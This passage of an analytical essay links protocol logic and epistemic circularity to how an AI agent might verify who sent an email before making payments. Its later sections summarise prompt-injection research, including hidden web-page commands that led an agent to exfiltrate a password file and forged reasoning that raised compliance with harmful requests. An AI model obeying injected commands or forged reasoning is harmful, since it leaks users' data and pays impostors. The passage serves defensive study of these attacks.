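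But B also relies on Nb to know whom the key is for. The part of message 3 that B can read contains Nb and Kab but no names. B can connect the key with A only because B encrypted Nb together with A's name in message 2. According to *An Alternate Explanation of two BAN-logic "failures"* (van Oorschot, 1994), if Nb is sent in cleartext, B can still conclude that the key is fresh, that S knows it and that S means it for B and one other party. However, B is no longer justified in believing that the other party is A.

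Abadi and Needham (1994), in *Prudent Engineering Practice for Cryptographic Protocols*, accepted that the suggestion was wrong. They wrote that they had been "rather bold" in assigning meanings to the messages, perhaps through inexperience. The protocol's designers had used nonces as substitutes for names, and encryption to tie the two together. Abadi and Needham proposed instead that S put both names next to the key in its reply. The nonces can then be sent in cleartext after all, and the protocol needs less encryption than the original.

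Mao and Boyd published the attack first, and Paulson found it independently, as he reports in *The Inductive Approach to Verifying Cryptographic Protocols* (1998). In his method, the analyst defines every sequence of events that a protocol and an active attacker could produce, then uses the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that certain things never happen in any of them. When a proof fails, the step where it fails can point to an attack.

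Paulson kept the faulty version as a warning. In the Isabelle file *Theory OtwayRees_Bad* (1996), he notes that it still has provable "impressive-looking properties", including one about keeping keys from the spy. Those proofs are correct, but the protocol is still open to an attacker in the middle. He found the attack when he tried to prove other lemmas.

### Was the logic at fault?

Boyd and Mao (1994), in *On a Limitation of BAN Logic*, argued that analysts could easily use the logic to approve unsound protocols. They gave two examples, and van Oorschot replied to both.

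One example was the original Otway-Rees protocol with a careless server. The server uses the cleartext names in message 2 to look up the keys, then decrypts the two sections and checks only that both contain the same names. An intruder C can intercept message 2, change the cleartext "B" to "C", and replace B's section with one that still names A and B but is encrypted under C's key. The encrypted names match, so the server sends the new key in a form that C can read. A believes it shares the key with B but actually shares it with C. A server that also compared the cleartext names with the encrypted ones would detect the change.

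The BAN analysis appears to be the same for both servers, which Boyd and Mao took as a sign that idealization was at fault. Van Oorschot pointed to the premise "A believes (S controls (A ←K→ B))", under which A relies on S to authenticate B. That trust is misplaced when the server is careless, so the proof does not apply. In his view, a BAN proof shows only that the conclusions hold if the premises do, and a merit of the logic is that the analyst has to write the premises down.

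In Boyd and Mao's other example, the simplified Otway-Rees protocol, van Oorschot agreed that the idealization was wrong but blamed the analyst. The subscript in "Kab" is a label that people add for convenience, and the key itself is just a number. He proposed that an analyst should read a key as "a good key for A and B" only if the sender and the recipient can both work out who A and B are, for example from names encrypted alongside the key or from a nonce they have already tied to those names.

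Van Oorschot's defence of the rules succeeds, since they don't lead from true premises to a false conclusion in either example. But it is less reassuring to someone who wants to know whether a protocol is safe, because the premise about S looks just as reasonable for the careless server as for the careful one. Telling the two apart requires a closer study of what S checks. Van Oorschot also conceded that idealization is hard to automate or prove correct and "remains the most critical step".

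The careless server also shows that cleartext, which Burrows and colleagues left out of their analysis, can do damage even when no proof relies on it. In this attack, the server chose which key to use based on a forged name in cleartext.

Syverson and van Oorschot (1996), in *A Unified Cryptographic Protocol Logic*, later identified a more general problem with idealization, which is that it gives each message a single meaning for both what the sender intended and what the recipient understands. In the shared-key Needham-Schroeder protocol, B sends A a nonce encrypted under the new key. Burrows and colleagues read this message as including B's assurance that the key is good, since B would not otherwise have sent it. They could then derive that A believes B trusts the key.

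But A has never seen the nonce before and can't recognise it. An attacker can cut B off and send A a random string of the right length. A "decrypts" the string into another random-looking number and carries on, although B has taken no part. Syverson and van Oorschot stress that Burrows and colleagues did not set out to cover this attack, because they assumed that a recipient can always tell whether it has decrypted with the right key. Syverson and van Oorschot's own logic requires the analyst to state separately which parts of a message the recipient can recognise and how the recipient interprets them. They acknowledge that those statements can be wrong too.

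The same misunderstanding can occur when an agent reads Dana's signed email. She may have meant "approved" as a comment on the supplier, while the agent takes it as permission to pay.

### Abadi and Needham's principles

Abadi and Needham drew eleven principles from errors of this kind. They describe them as informal guidelines that are neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct protocol, but that would have prevented many published mistakes. Six of them bear most directly on origin:

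| Principle | Advice | A case where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A recipient should be able to recover a message's meaning from its content alone | The nameless key in Otway-Rees |
| 3 | If the meaning depends on who a principal is, include the principal's name | Message 2 of the Needham-Schroeder public-key protocol |
| 5 | Don't infer from a signature on encrypted material that the signer knew the contents | The private data in X.509 |
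| 6 | Be clear about what a nonce guarantees, since one that proves freshness may not link a message to a party | The simplified Otway-Rees protocol |
| 10 | A recipient should be able to tell which protocol, run and step a message belongs to | The reply that Lowe's intruder moved between sessions |
| 11 | Know which trust relations the protocol depends on, and why they are acceptable | Boyd and Mao's careless server |

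Lowe presents his fix as an instance of principle 3. Abadi and Needham illustrate the principle with Denning and Sacco's public-key protocol, in which A sends B a new key with a timestamp. A signs both and then encrypts the result so that only B can read it. B can remove the outer encryption, encrypt the signed contents again for a third party, C, and pose to C as A until the timestamp expires. A's signature is genuine, but C wrongly believes that A was writing to C. A can prevent this by including both A's and B's names in the signed part.

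A name helps in these protocols because a key protects it from alteration, whereas nothing protects the name in Dana's cleartext email.

Principle 11 also covers the assumption that Lowe's attack exploited. A year before Lowe published the attack, Abadi and Needham observed that people usually assume both parties to an authentication exchange are honest. They wrote that anyone who relies on this assumption should state it.

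### Paulson's assessment

In *The Descent of BAN*, Paulson credits BAN logic with setting the research agenda for nearly a decade, at a time when the problem had seemed intractable. Its proofs were short, and an analyst could put each step into plain English. It was particularly good at reasoning about freshness and authenticity. In the Yahalom protocol, B receives a new key with no direct evidence that it is fresh, and has to infer its freshness from a secret nonce encrypted under the key. BAN logic captures that argument easily, but Paulson found it much harder to express in his own inductive method.

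Paulson also notes that BAN logic ignored all unencrypted text, so it could "verify" a protocol that broadcast the new key for everyone to read. He considers some of the criticism unfair, since the logic assumed that a protocol would not give away its secrets, and cryptanalysts already had ways to investigate that. He thinks all such logics share a more lasting difficulty, which is that many attacks come down to disagreements about the working assumptions. He calls Lowe's attack a classic example because it involves an insider, while the traditional view was that all criminals were outsiders. Needham himself called the logic obsolete. Paulson replies that the BAN paper is not obsolete and still recommends it as a tutorial.

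Researchers have since built much stronger tools, and Paulson regards the verification of protocols under perfect encryption as essentially solved. But a proof that assumes ordinary encryption may not cover the real protocol. Paulson once studied a protocol for authenticating a large group, whose designers had replaced encryption with a simpler operation called exclusive-or to avoid American export controls. He could not reason about exclusive-or, so he proved the correctness of a version with ordinary encryption. Ryan and Schneider then pointed out that the real protocol was broken, because any dishonest participant could obtain every key the server gave out in that run.

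### The hidden premises

All these failures involved trust anchors that the designers or analysts had overlooked, or had stated without others noticing. Applied to the payments company, they are of seven kinds:

- **Everyone with a valid key is honest.** A supplier with its own login might try to pose as Dana.
- **A message belongs to the exchange in which it arrives.** Someone may have copied Dana's signed approval from an earlier one.
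- **The signer knew the contents.** Dana can sign an encrypted attachment that she has never been able to open.
- **The message is about the parties the recipient has in mind.** Dana may have signed "approved" for a different supplier, or in a reply to somebody else.
- **An intermediary made the checks that others rely on.** The mail server may pass on a sender's name without comparing it with anything.
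- **The recipient understands the message as the sender meant it.** The agent may read an order into a remark.
- **The software in use matches the design that somebody analysed.** A later update to the scaffold may have dropped a check.

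## Is an agent's reasoning about who sent a message circular?

Suppose the company's agent pays invoice 4471, and an auditor asks why it believed Dana sent the email. The agent could point to her name in the text, her writing style, details an outsider would be unlikely to know, or the text's position in the transcript, but each of these answers leaves out a premise.

| What the agent observes | Missing premise |
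|---|---|
| The message contains the words "This is Dana from finance" | What the message states about its sender is true |
| The message reads like Dana's other messages | Nobody else would send the agent a message that reads like hers |
| The message mentions invoice 4471 and today's deadline | Only Dana could mention them |
| The message sits in the user's turn | The scaffold puts text there only if Dana typed it |

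Each argument validly concludes "Dana sent this message" once the missing premise is added. The auditor still needs to know whether the premise is true and what grounds the agent has for it. The argument is unsupported if the agent has no grounds, and circular if its only grounds come from the source it is trying to assess.

### Trusting a message about itself

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, distinguishes epistemic circularity from logical circularity, in which the conclusion is one of the premises. In an epistemically circular argument, the conclusion is not a premise, but a person must already rely on it to accept the premises.

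Alston's main example is an argument that the senses are reliable. Someone lists many beliefs they formed by looking and listening, notes whether each was true, and finds that 97% were. No premise states that the senses are reliable, but to check that there really was a tree in front of the observer, somebody has to look at the tree, a photograph of it, or an instrument. Alston thinks such an argument can sometimes justify its conclusion. However, it can't rationally persuade a person who truly doubts the senses, because that person has no reason to accept the premises. The auditor who doubts the email is in the same position.

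Concluding that Dana sent an email because it has Dana's name on it is circular if the agent has only the email. The agent needs a reason to believe the email names its real sender, and it can look for one only in the email itself.

Barnett (2013) calls this self-verification in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*. In his example, Raymond visits an island where knights answer every question correctly, knaves answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. He asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?" The stranger says yes and Raymond believes him, although a knave would also have said yes. An agent that replies to the email to ask "Are you really Dana?" makes the same mistake, since Dana and an impostor would both say yes.

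The premise could have support from outside the message. If the company's mail server rejects any message whose sender line doesn't match the account that sent it, the agent has reason to trust the sender line. That reason depends on how the server works, and the words "This is Dana from finance" in the body don't strengthen it.

### Writing like Dana

The argument from style is not circular in itself. The agent may have samples of Dana's writing from the chat window, where she has to log in, and it can compare the email with those. But the samples only show how Dana writes, not how well other people can imitate her, so the premise that nobody else would send such a message is unsupported.

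The argument becomes circular if the samples come from the inbox. Suppose an email in Dana's name arrives every day for ten days. Each day the agent believes Dana sent it and notes that the name matches the sender. After ten days it has ten matches out of ten and concludes that emails in Dana's name come from Dana.

Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and their standard example comes from Jonathan Vogel (2000). As Titelbaum restates it, a driver called Roxanne has a working fuel gauge but has never checked that it works. Each time she looks, the gauge reads "F", so she believes that the tank is full and notes that the reading matches the tank's contents. Her record of matches is bound to be perfect because she learns what is in the tank only from the gauge.

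Barnett explains why it is hard to say where Roxanne goes wrong. If she is justified in believing on the first day that the tank is full, she also seems justified in believing that the gauge was right that day. By the tenth day she would be justified in believing that it had made no errors, and then that it was reliable, since a run of correct readings is good evidence of reliability. Philosophers who accept the first belief but not the last must reject one of the steps between them. If they reject the step to the second belief, they have to say that a person can be justified in believing something and have no justification for believing what they can see follows from it.

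Barnett argues, with some qualifications, that the reasoning goes wrong at the first belief. If a source's reliability is open to question, nobody is justified in trusting it about anything, including its own reliability. On this view, if an agent has no prior grounds for trusting what an email says about its sender, it also has no grounds for trusting what the email says finance approved.

In *Easy Knowledge and Other Epistemic Virtues*, Weatherson is more tolerant of people who learn from their senses that their senses are accurate. He still finds something defective in using a source to test itself, and suggests that a test should produce sensitive knowledge, which roughly means that the tester would not have believed the device was working if it had been broken. The agent's ten matches fail that standard because it would have recorded them no matter who wrote the emails. If it had phoned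 Dana after each email, a forgery would have shown up as a mismatch.

### Knowing what Dana knows

The argument from inside knowledge can be sound. It has the same form as BAN logic's rule for shared secrets such as passwords.

Mentioning invoice 4471 is weak evidence that Dana sent the message, because the supplier printed the number and anyone who handled the invoice could repeat it. An agent that assumes only Dana could mention it is guessing about what outsiders know, so this version of the argument is unsupported. A real password would be better evidence, but only until somebody sent it in cleartext, because anyone who could read that email could then use it. Lowe's attack on the Needham-Schroeder protocol succeeded because each honest party wrongly believed that a number was still secret.

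An agent's reasoning about who sent a message can become circular. Suppose an email in Dana's name mentions a confidential contract on Monday, and another email mentions the same contract on Tuesday. The agent may conclude that Dana wrote Tuesday's email because she knows about the contract, but it learned that from Monday's email, which she may not have written either. The agent can infer only that whoever wrote Tuesday's email also wrote Monday's, had read it, or knew about the contract in some other way.

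### Appearing in the user's turn

The argument from the user's turn assumes that the scaffold reserves that turn for text from Dana's login, and it is sound if and only if that assumption is true.

*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) proves that one authorisation scheme depends on evidence from outside the transcript. The scheme preserves what a user has authorised when the scaffold shortens a long conversation. Each genuine user turn has a witness, which is separate evidence that the turn is authentic. A gate releases the record of turns only after checking the witnesses and the order and count of the turns. Without the witnesses, someone could replace a genuine turn with a forgery that has the same user role and turn number. The order and count would still be correct, so the gate would release the forgery.

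If the developer's standing instructions state that everything in the user's turn comes from logged-in staff, the agent has some support for its premise about the channel, provided that only the developer can write those instructions. If the same statement appears in an email, the agent would be using the email's own claim as evidence that the email can be trusted.

### Knowledge that comes too easily

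Bootstrapping takes ten emails, but a related fault needs only one. McBride (2017), in *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge*, recounts a case from the philosopher Stewart Cohen. Cohen and his son are shopping for a red table, and his son worries that the one in front of them might be a white table under red lights. Cohen considers answering that the table looks red, so it is red, and a red table is not a white table under red lights. The reasoning is valid, but it hardly settles the worry, since Cohen has not checked the lights. An agent could dismiss impostors in the same way:

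1. Dana sent this email. (The agent believes this because her name is on it.)
2. If Dana sent this email, no stranger posing as Dana sent it.
3. So no stranger posing as Dana sent this email.

Cohen objects that this kind of reasoning makes real evidence irrelevant. A shopper would not need to know anything about the lighting, and the agent would not need to know how often strangers pose as finance staff.

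One way to block the reasoning is to require that people know a source is reliable before they can get knowledge from it. Many philosophers reject that requirement and allow what Cohen calls basic knowledge, which a person gets from a source before knowing that it is reliable. *Frictional Coherentism* (Wright, 2011) discusses the resulting dilemma. People seem free to bootstrap without the requirement, but if it holds, it is hard to see how anyone could start to learn from their senses, because they would have to use their senses to find out that those senses were reliable.

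The dilemma is less serious for email. The company can investigate its mail system without believing anything in the inbox, so it can adopt the requirement for email and still learn from its messages. For instance, if Dana registers a public key in person, then before any signed email arrives, the company already has a reason to rule out a stranger as the sender. The agent can use that reason when it reads her email.

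### Why text cannot identify its writer

Kawada and Kellis give a mathematical argument that an agent can't identify a message's origin from text that the sender controls. They consider a model that gives extra weight to information from a tool, where the extra weight depends only on the transcript. If a tool and a user can produce the same transcript, the model has to treat it the same way in both cases. Anyone who can write that transcript therefore gets the extra weight intended for the tool.

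The argument also applies to Dana and a stranger. Let *t* be a transcript, Q₁(*t*) the probability of that transcript when Dana is the sender, and Q₀(*t*) its probability when a stranger is. Let π be the probability, before the agent reads anything, that Dana is the sender. The best possible rule picks the more probable sender for each transcript. When there are separate possible transcripts to add up, its chance of being wrong is:

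```
error = sum over all t of  min( π Q₁(t), (1 − π) Q₀(t) )
```

If Dana and a stranger are equally likely beforehand, the best rule's error rate becomes ½(1 − TV). TV is the total variation distance, which measures how much the two senders' probabilities of producing each transcript differ. It is 1 if no transcript could come from both senders, and then the best rule never makes a mistake. It is 0 if each transcript is equally likely to come from either sender, and then the best rule is wrong half the time.

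Halpern and colleagues had already shown that an agent can't know who sent a string that either of two people could have sent. Kawada and Kellis add a measure of how well the agent can guess. Their result is weaker when the forger is clumsy, because an overlap between the two sets of transcripts rules out certainty but not good guesses. The error reaches one half only when the forger can match everything the rule uses. A company that makes payments based on emails should plan for a forger that skilled, since forgers can study real emails and improve their imitations.

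*Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* (2024) reaches a similar result about identifying which language model wrote a text. It represents each model's possible outputs as a set of strings. If a sample belongs to two models' sets, the sample alone cannot show which model wrote it. With a finite list of possible models, enough text will eventually identify the right one, but this is not generally possible with an infinite list. An agent with one short email has much less text, and it usually has no complete list of possible senders.

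A message authentication code avoids the problem because the sender controls the words but not the result of the check. In Kawada and Kellis's analysis, the genuine code always passes, while a code from a stranger without the key passes with probability at most 2^(−κ), where κ is the key's length in bits. If the two senders are equally likely beforehand, the chance of error is at most 2^(−κ−1). For a 128-bit key, that is less than one in 10³⁸.

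This bound applies only when the stranger has to guess, so it doesn't cover a stolen key or a replayed email. Based on the result, Kawada and Kellis recommend that developers authenticate privileged channels outside writable text.

### How much style changes the odds

An agent might accept all this and still reply that it only needs to be probably right. Bayes' rule shows how much help it can get from Dana's style. The odds that an email is genuine, after the agent has seen the style, are:

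```
new odds = old odds × (how often Dana's emails have this style
                       ÷ how often forged emails have it)
```

Suppose 10,000 emails arrive in Dana's name and 100 are forgeries, so the odds that any one of them is genuine are 99 to 1. Dana writes in her usual style 90% of the time. The table compares forgers who match that style 90% of the time with forgers who match it 30% of the time.

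| Emails | From Dana | Forged | Odds of being genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9,900 | 100 | 99 to 1 |
| In her style, if forgers match it 90% of the time | 8,910 | 90 | 99 to 1 |
| In her style, if forgers match it 30% of the time | 8,910 | 30 | 297 to 1 |
| Not in her style, if forgers match it 30% of the time | 990 | 70 | About 14 to 1 |

If the forgers match Dana's style as often as she does, a match is no evidence of who sent the email, and the odds that it is genuine stay at 99 to 1. This is true however close the resemblance is, because the odds depend on how often forgers achieve it. If the forgers match her style only a third as often as she does, a match triples the odds to 297 to 1, and the probability that the email is genuine rises from 99% to about 99.7%.

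Even in the second case, an agent whose only goal is to minimize mistakes should ignore style. An email that doesn't sound like Dana is still about 14 times more likely to be genuine than forged, so the agent should accept every email as genuine. Its only mistakes will be the 1% of emails that are forged, which matches the minimum error given by Kawada and Kellis's formula.

Style is more useful if the company cares about what each mistake costs. The agent could pay the requests written in Dana's style and have someone phone her about the other 1,060. At £1,000 each, it would pay out £30,000 on forgeries instead of £100,000. But the saving depends on the forgers continuing to imitate her badly. Once they learn what the agent looks for, they have a strong incentive to raise the share of forgeries that match her style from 30% towards 90%. They can also send more emails, which lowers the odds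 that an email is genuine before the agent considers its style.

The agent also can't treat Dana's name, her style and her knowledge of the invoice as independent evidence, because a forger who has read one of her old emails about the invoice could supply all three. The agent would be wrong to triple the odds for each clue and arrive at 2,673 to 1.

A valid signature changes the odds far more, though how much depends on the trust anchors. Suppose Dana signs all her emails, and one forgery in 10,000 comes from somebody who has stolen her key. If we ignore the tiny chance of a lucky guess, a valid signature multiplies the odds by 10,000, from 99:1 to 990,000:1. A longer key would hardly improve them, because almost all the remaining risk comes from theft, which the company could reduce by storing the key more safely.

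### Does every check rest on unproved assumptions?

The agent's defenders could point out that signatures depend on assumptions too. Every derivation in BAN logic starts from beliefs that the logic does not prove, such as the belief that a key belongs to Dana. They could argue that if the company may assume this, the agent may assume that the email correctly identifies its sender.

Alston's work offers them some support. He considers the demand that people be justified in trusting a source before they can be justified in beliefs based on it. If a clear view of a tree needs support from a justified belief that such views are reliable, then the view and that belief together should need support from another justified belief, and so on without end. People have to stop somewhere, and Alston asks, "if at some point, why not at the outset?" He suggests that people are justified in believing what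 their senses present to them unless they have overriding reasons to the contrary.

If an agent applied a similar principle to email, the exception would apply, because an agent that knows anyone can write to the inbox has a strong reason not to take a sender's name at face value. The principle also comes from a discussion of what Alston calls basic sources, such as perception. A source is basic if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability has to use premises that come from the source itself. Email is not basic, because the company can phone Dana or ask her in person. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* argues that accepting circular arguments causes more serious problems than even Alston thought, but the company does not need circular arguments to check email.

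The two assumptions also differ in how easily an opponent can make them false. A stranger can make "emails in Dana's name come from Dana" false by sending an email under her name. But "only Dana has her private key" stays true unless someone steals the key or tricks her into revealing it. The company can make such theft or trickery harder, and can investigate whether either has happened without relying on the emails in question.

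Still, the defenders have a point about the model considered alone, because everything it learns arrives in the transcript, including any report from the scaffold that a signature passed verification. Alston similarly observes that however many cameras and instruments people use, somebody eventually has to look at the result. The transcript may therefore be a basic source for the model, which would leave it without a non-circular argument that the transcript is trustworthy. Alston thinks people are in the same situation with their senses. If they insist on an argument for every premise, they end up assuming what they set out to show.

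The comparison is limited because strangers can write part of what a model reads, but they do not normally control what a person sees in order to obtain a payment. An agent also includes a scaffold, which can verify a signature by calculation and block a payment if the check fails, regardless of the model's conclusion about the sender.

### Is a reliable channel enough?

Another defence accepts that the agent can't show that its channel is reliable but denies that it has to. Suppose the user's turn does in fact contain only what Dana types after logging in. The agent has never considered why it trusts that turn, but its beliefs about who is speaking there are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines process reliabilism as the view that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process formed it. On that view, the agent's beliefs would be justified. Alston also distinguishes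 being justified from the activity of justifying, and notes that people would have very few justified beliefs if they had to argue for each one.

This defence works for the user's turn as described. The premise about the scaffold is true, so the agent's argument is sound even if the agent can't explain why the premise is true. But whether a process is reliable depends partly on how we describe it, which Alston calls a "thorny question" for theories based on reliability. "Believing that Dana wrote the text in this company's user turn" may be a reliable process, while "believing that the user wrote whatever has a user tag" is unreliable across all the companies that use the same model. The model may form its beliefs the same way in every scaffold, unable to tell from the transcript which kind it is in.

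Attackers create a further difficulty. Alston defines reliability by how a source performs in the situations people normally meet, so a source can be reliable even if it would fail in a world where a demon deceives everyone. An open inbox connected to a payment system is closer to that world than most places are, because impostors adapt to whatever the agent is known to believe.

Vogel devised Roxanne's case as an objection to reliabilism. Her gauge is reliable, so the theory counts her beliefs about the tank as justified, and it then seems to justify her conclusion about the gauge as well. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* states a version of the theory that also requires the believer to have no defeaters, or reasons that undermine the belief. Vogel's objection still applies to this version, because Roxanne has no particular reason to doubt her gauge. But an agent that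 trusts names in emails despite knowing that anyone can write to the inbox does have a defeater, so it would be unjustified even if, by luck, only Dana had ever written.

The company also has to decide whether to let the agent make payments, and a justification that nobody can identify does not help it decide. But the company does not have to rely on what the agent can show. Its engineers can read the scaffold's code, test the login, and send a harmless email to see whether its text appears in the user's turn. These checks give them grounds for the premise about the user's turn that do not depend on trusting any message found there.

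## How do language models in fact judge who is speaking?

The payments company's engineers can confirm that only what Dana types reaches the user's turn, but the model still has to use the tag that marks where each piece of text came from. If it instead judges who is speaking by how the text sounds, it may treat an email that sounds like a user's request as a real one, even though the scaffold correctly tagged the email as a tool result.

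We can't fully determine how a model judges who is speaking from its behavior alone. A model that obeys a command hidden in a web page may have mistaken the command for the user's, or it may have registered where the command came from and obeyed anyway. Ye and colleagues tried to tell these two cases apart by taking measurements inside the model.

### Measuring the role a model perceives

For each token it reads, a model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from those numbers. Ye and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a token's role was system, user, tool, assistant or reasoning. Many models now use the reasoning role to work through a problem before they answer.

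Ordinary conversations would have been poor training data. User messages have user tags and also sound like users, so a probe could learn the sound and ignore the tag. Ye and colleagues instead took passages of web text that were not conversations and put each passage inside all five tags in turn, which gave about 1,250 sequences per model. The words were identical across roles, so the probe could learn only what the tag did to the hidden states. It gives each role *r* a probability:

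```
P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / (sum over all roles s of exp(w_s · h + b_s))
```

Here *h* is the token's hidden state, and the probe learns the weights *w* and *b*. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the user role "Userness" and name the other scores the same way. They accepted a probe only if it also identified roles in real, correctly tagged conversations, which were not in its training data.

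The researchers first tried the probes on gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open models, using a conversation about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning scored 85% on average for the reasoning role. With no tags, it scored 83%. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, the reasoning still scored 85%, and its Userness was 2%.

They then measured the human-written messages in 200 public conversations, first under user tags and then under tool tags. The tool-tag version resembles a request hidden in an email or web page.

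| Model | Userness under user tags | Userness under tool tags | Toolness under tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Changing the tag lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 percentage points. If models judged the speaker by the tag alone, Userness would be close to zero in the third column. Assistant-style text was even less sensitive to the tag, and still scored 85% to 98% for the assistant role inside tool tags.

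For the system role, position mattered more than style. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the start of the transcript scored close to 100% for the system role, while a genuine system message that began at the hundredth token scored about 5%.

### A thousand attempts to hijack an agent

Ye and colleagues tested whether these scores are connected with what the model does, using an agent built on gpt-oss-20b that could run commands on a computer. They asked it to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to send a file of passwords to an outside server. They kept the command the same but surrounded it with 212 different framings. Some explicitly attributed the command to the user, others attributed it to a tool, and others gave no source.

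The 1,000 attempts were grouped by the Userness of the command itself, measured without the framing. The agent sent the file in 2% of the attempts in the group with the lowest Userness and in 70% of those in the group with the highest.

Only 24% of the framings attributed the command to the user, but all of the top 5% by Userness did. The probe was trained only on real tags, so a plain statement about the source had moved the command towards the internal state that a real user tag produces. "This is Dana from finance" is also a statement about the source, but Ye and colleagues tested claims about roles, not named people.

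Framings that name the user might also work for some other reason. Ye and colleagues tested this with a regression that held the stated role fixed, and Userness still predicted success. An increase of ten percentage points in Userness went with about 1.8 times the odds of success. But the framings may have differed in other ways that affect obedience, and the researchers did not change the hidden states directly, so the experiment is better evidence that Userness predicts hijacking than that Userness causes it.

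### Text that imitates the model's own reasoning

Ye and colleagues have stronger evidence about cause for the reasoning role. A model is supposed to trust its own reasoning and act on it. They placed arguments that a harmful request was permissible inside user messages, written in the style of a model's reasoning. They tested six OpenAI models on 313 harmful requests. The models complied with at most 4% of the requests without the forged reasoning, and with 60% on average with it.

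The quality of the argument hardly mattered. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60% of the time, and plausible ones worked 63% of the time. But when another language model rewrote the forgeries in ordinary prose, keeping the argument but removing the style, their success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

The probe results fit this pattern. In gpt-oss-20b, the forged reasoning scored 79% for the reasoning role, higher than the model's genuine reasoning at 68%. The rewritten version scored 29%, and the probes classified most of it as user text. The model may act on text that looks like its own reasoning without checking the argument again.

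Forged reasoning also worked through web pages. Without it, commands hidden in a page succeeded 0% to 2% of the time against most of the models and 26% of the time against gpt-oss-20b. When forged reasoning accompanied the commands, they succeeded 56% to 70% of the time.

### Can a model recognise its own words?

BAN logic requires principals to recognise their own messages, so that they don't mistake them for someone else's. Forged reasoning causes the opposite mistake, in which a model treats someone else's message as its own. Avoiding either mistake requires a principal to recognise its own messages, but a model's reasoning contains no mark that an outsider couldn't copy.

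Models have some ability to recognise their own text. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted text into models' own turns and then asked the models whether those turns contained text they had not written. They used everyday questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as indie games or blockbusters, so that a model would not object merely because the inserted text was harmful. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the insertions that argued against its preference, depending on their position, and never disowned text it had written, so only its denials of authorship were reliable in that test.

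More explicit prompting raised the detection rate for inserted reasoning to as much as 95%. But warning models in advance also led them to disown more of their own text. When Wang and colleagues simply asked models to continue an altered conversation, the models almost never mentioned the change. This result is more relevant to agents at work, which are not normally asked which words are their own.

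Models relied mostly on superficial clues. Rephrasing the inserted reasoning with a different model made Anthropic's models much more likely to notice it, and imitating the target model's own answers made detection less likely. In records of coding work, Claude Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left behind, and removing the tags changed the results considerably. Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all the coding work, including most of its own successes.

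*From Simulation to Enaction* helps explain where this ability comes from. In it, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured how uncertain models were about the next token while reading different texts. Each of five models was least uncertain when reading its own writing, even compared with other models' answers to the same questions. The effect was nearly absent in the smallest models tested and grew with model size. G. and Lindsey traced part of the effect to an internal signal of how surprising each incoming token is.

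When asked directly whether someone else had written the start of its answer, Llama-3.1-70B used a different method. It appeared to compare the answer with the topic it had settled on while reading the question. When G. and Lindsey replaced the model's stored record of the question with that of a different question, they could make it deny writing an answer it had generated itself. The reverse change could make it claim an inserted answer as its own.

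The first method depends on how predictable the text is to the model and the second on whether it fits the model's plans, so neither is a record of who wrote the text. If a supplier's agent runs on the same model as the payments company's agent, its messages would probably seem familiar to the payments company's agent because they would also be predictable. But G. and Lindsey tested older models on simple prompts and did not study agents whose transcripts mix their own words with emails and search results.

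Models are worse at identifying other models. Choi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, asked models which of five model families had produced a response. The models were right 33.8% of the time when the response came from a model released before their own training data ended, and 14.9% when it came from a newer one. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

### How much weight does a source get?

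Role also affects how readily a model accepts information. Kawada and Kellis gave nine models arithmetic problems along with a wrong answer from either a user or a tool. The odds that a model adopted the wrong answer were 3.4 to 107 times as high when the answer came from the tool.

The models also gave less weight to their own initial view when a tool disagreed with it. In Kawada and Kellis's analysis, a model's final preference between two answers depends on its initial preference and on a push from the message:

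```
final log-odds = w × initial log-odds + push from the message
```

A rational reader would have *w* = 1, because a message gives it no reason to discount what it already knew. The measured weights were between 0.30 and 0.85 for messages from a user and between 0.00 and 0.44 for messages from a tool. Llama-3.3-70B had the highest weight in both cases. If that model initially favoured its own answer by 100 to 1, the preference would shrink to about 50 to 1 after a user's message and about 8 to 1 after a tool's, before adding the push.

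All nine models adopted a wrong answer more often when the user attributed it to a calculator than when the user stated it as a belief, with a median difference of 17.6 percentage points. Both versions were in the user's turn, so the difference came entirely from the wording. Trusting a calculator more than a person's arithmetic is reasonable, but here the models had only the user's claim to have used one. When the answer came through the tool channel, the name of the tool made little difference.

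These results do not necessarily contradict Ye and colleagues' finding that tags have little effect. In Kawada and Kellis's experiment, the answers from tools also looked like tool output, so their comparison does not separate the effect of the tag from the effect of the format. Ye and colleagues used text whose style did not match its tag, as an attacker would.

In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) separated the effect of an instruction's real role from that of a label in the text. They gave 14 open models conflicting instructions and changed only how each instruction was presented. In one comparison, an operator's policy came first in the transcript, either in the real system message (the developer message for gpt-oss) or in a user message with a label naming the operator. In tasks about choosing tools and writing files, every model followed the policy over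 the conflicting instruction less often when it was in the system or developer message than when it was in the labelled user message. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points, and it appeared both with and without extended reasoning in models that allowed both.

The order of the instructions also mattered. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time, compared with 23% to 63% when they were in separate messages. By the researchers' keyword count, when the models chose one of the two instructions, at most 2.9% of their replies mentioned the conflict or hedged.

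### Misperceiving the source or ignoring it

Ye and colleagues conclude that prompt injection is mainly a failure of perception. Their probes covered four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and all 1,000 hijacking attempts used the smallest. The forged reasoning worked on more models, including closed ones, but there the researchers could observe only behaviour.

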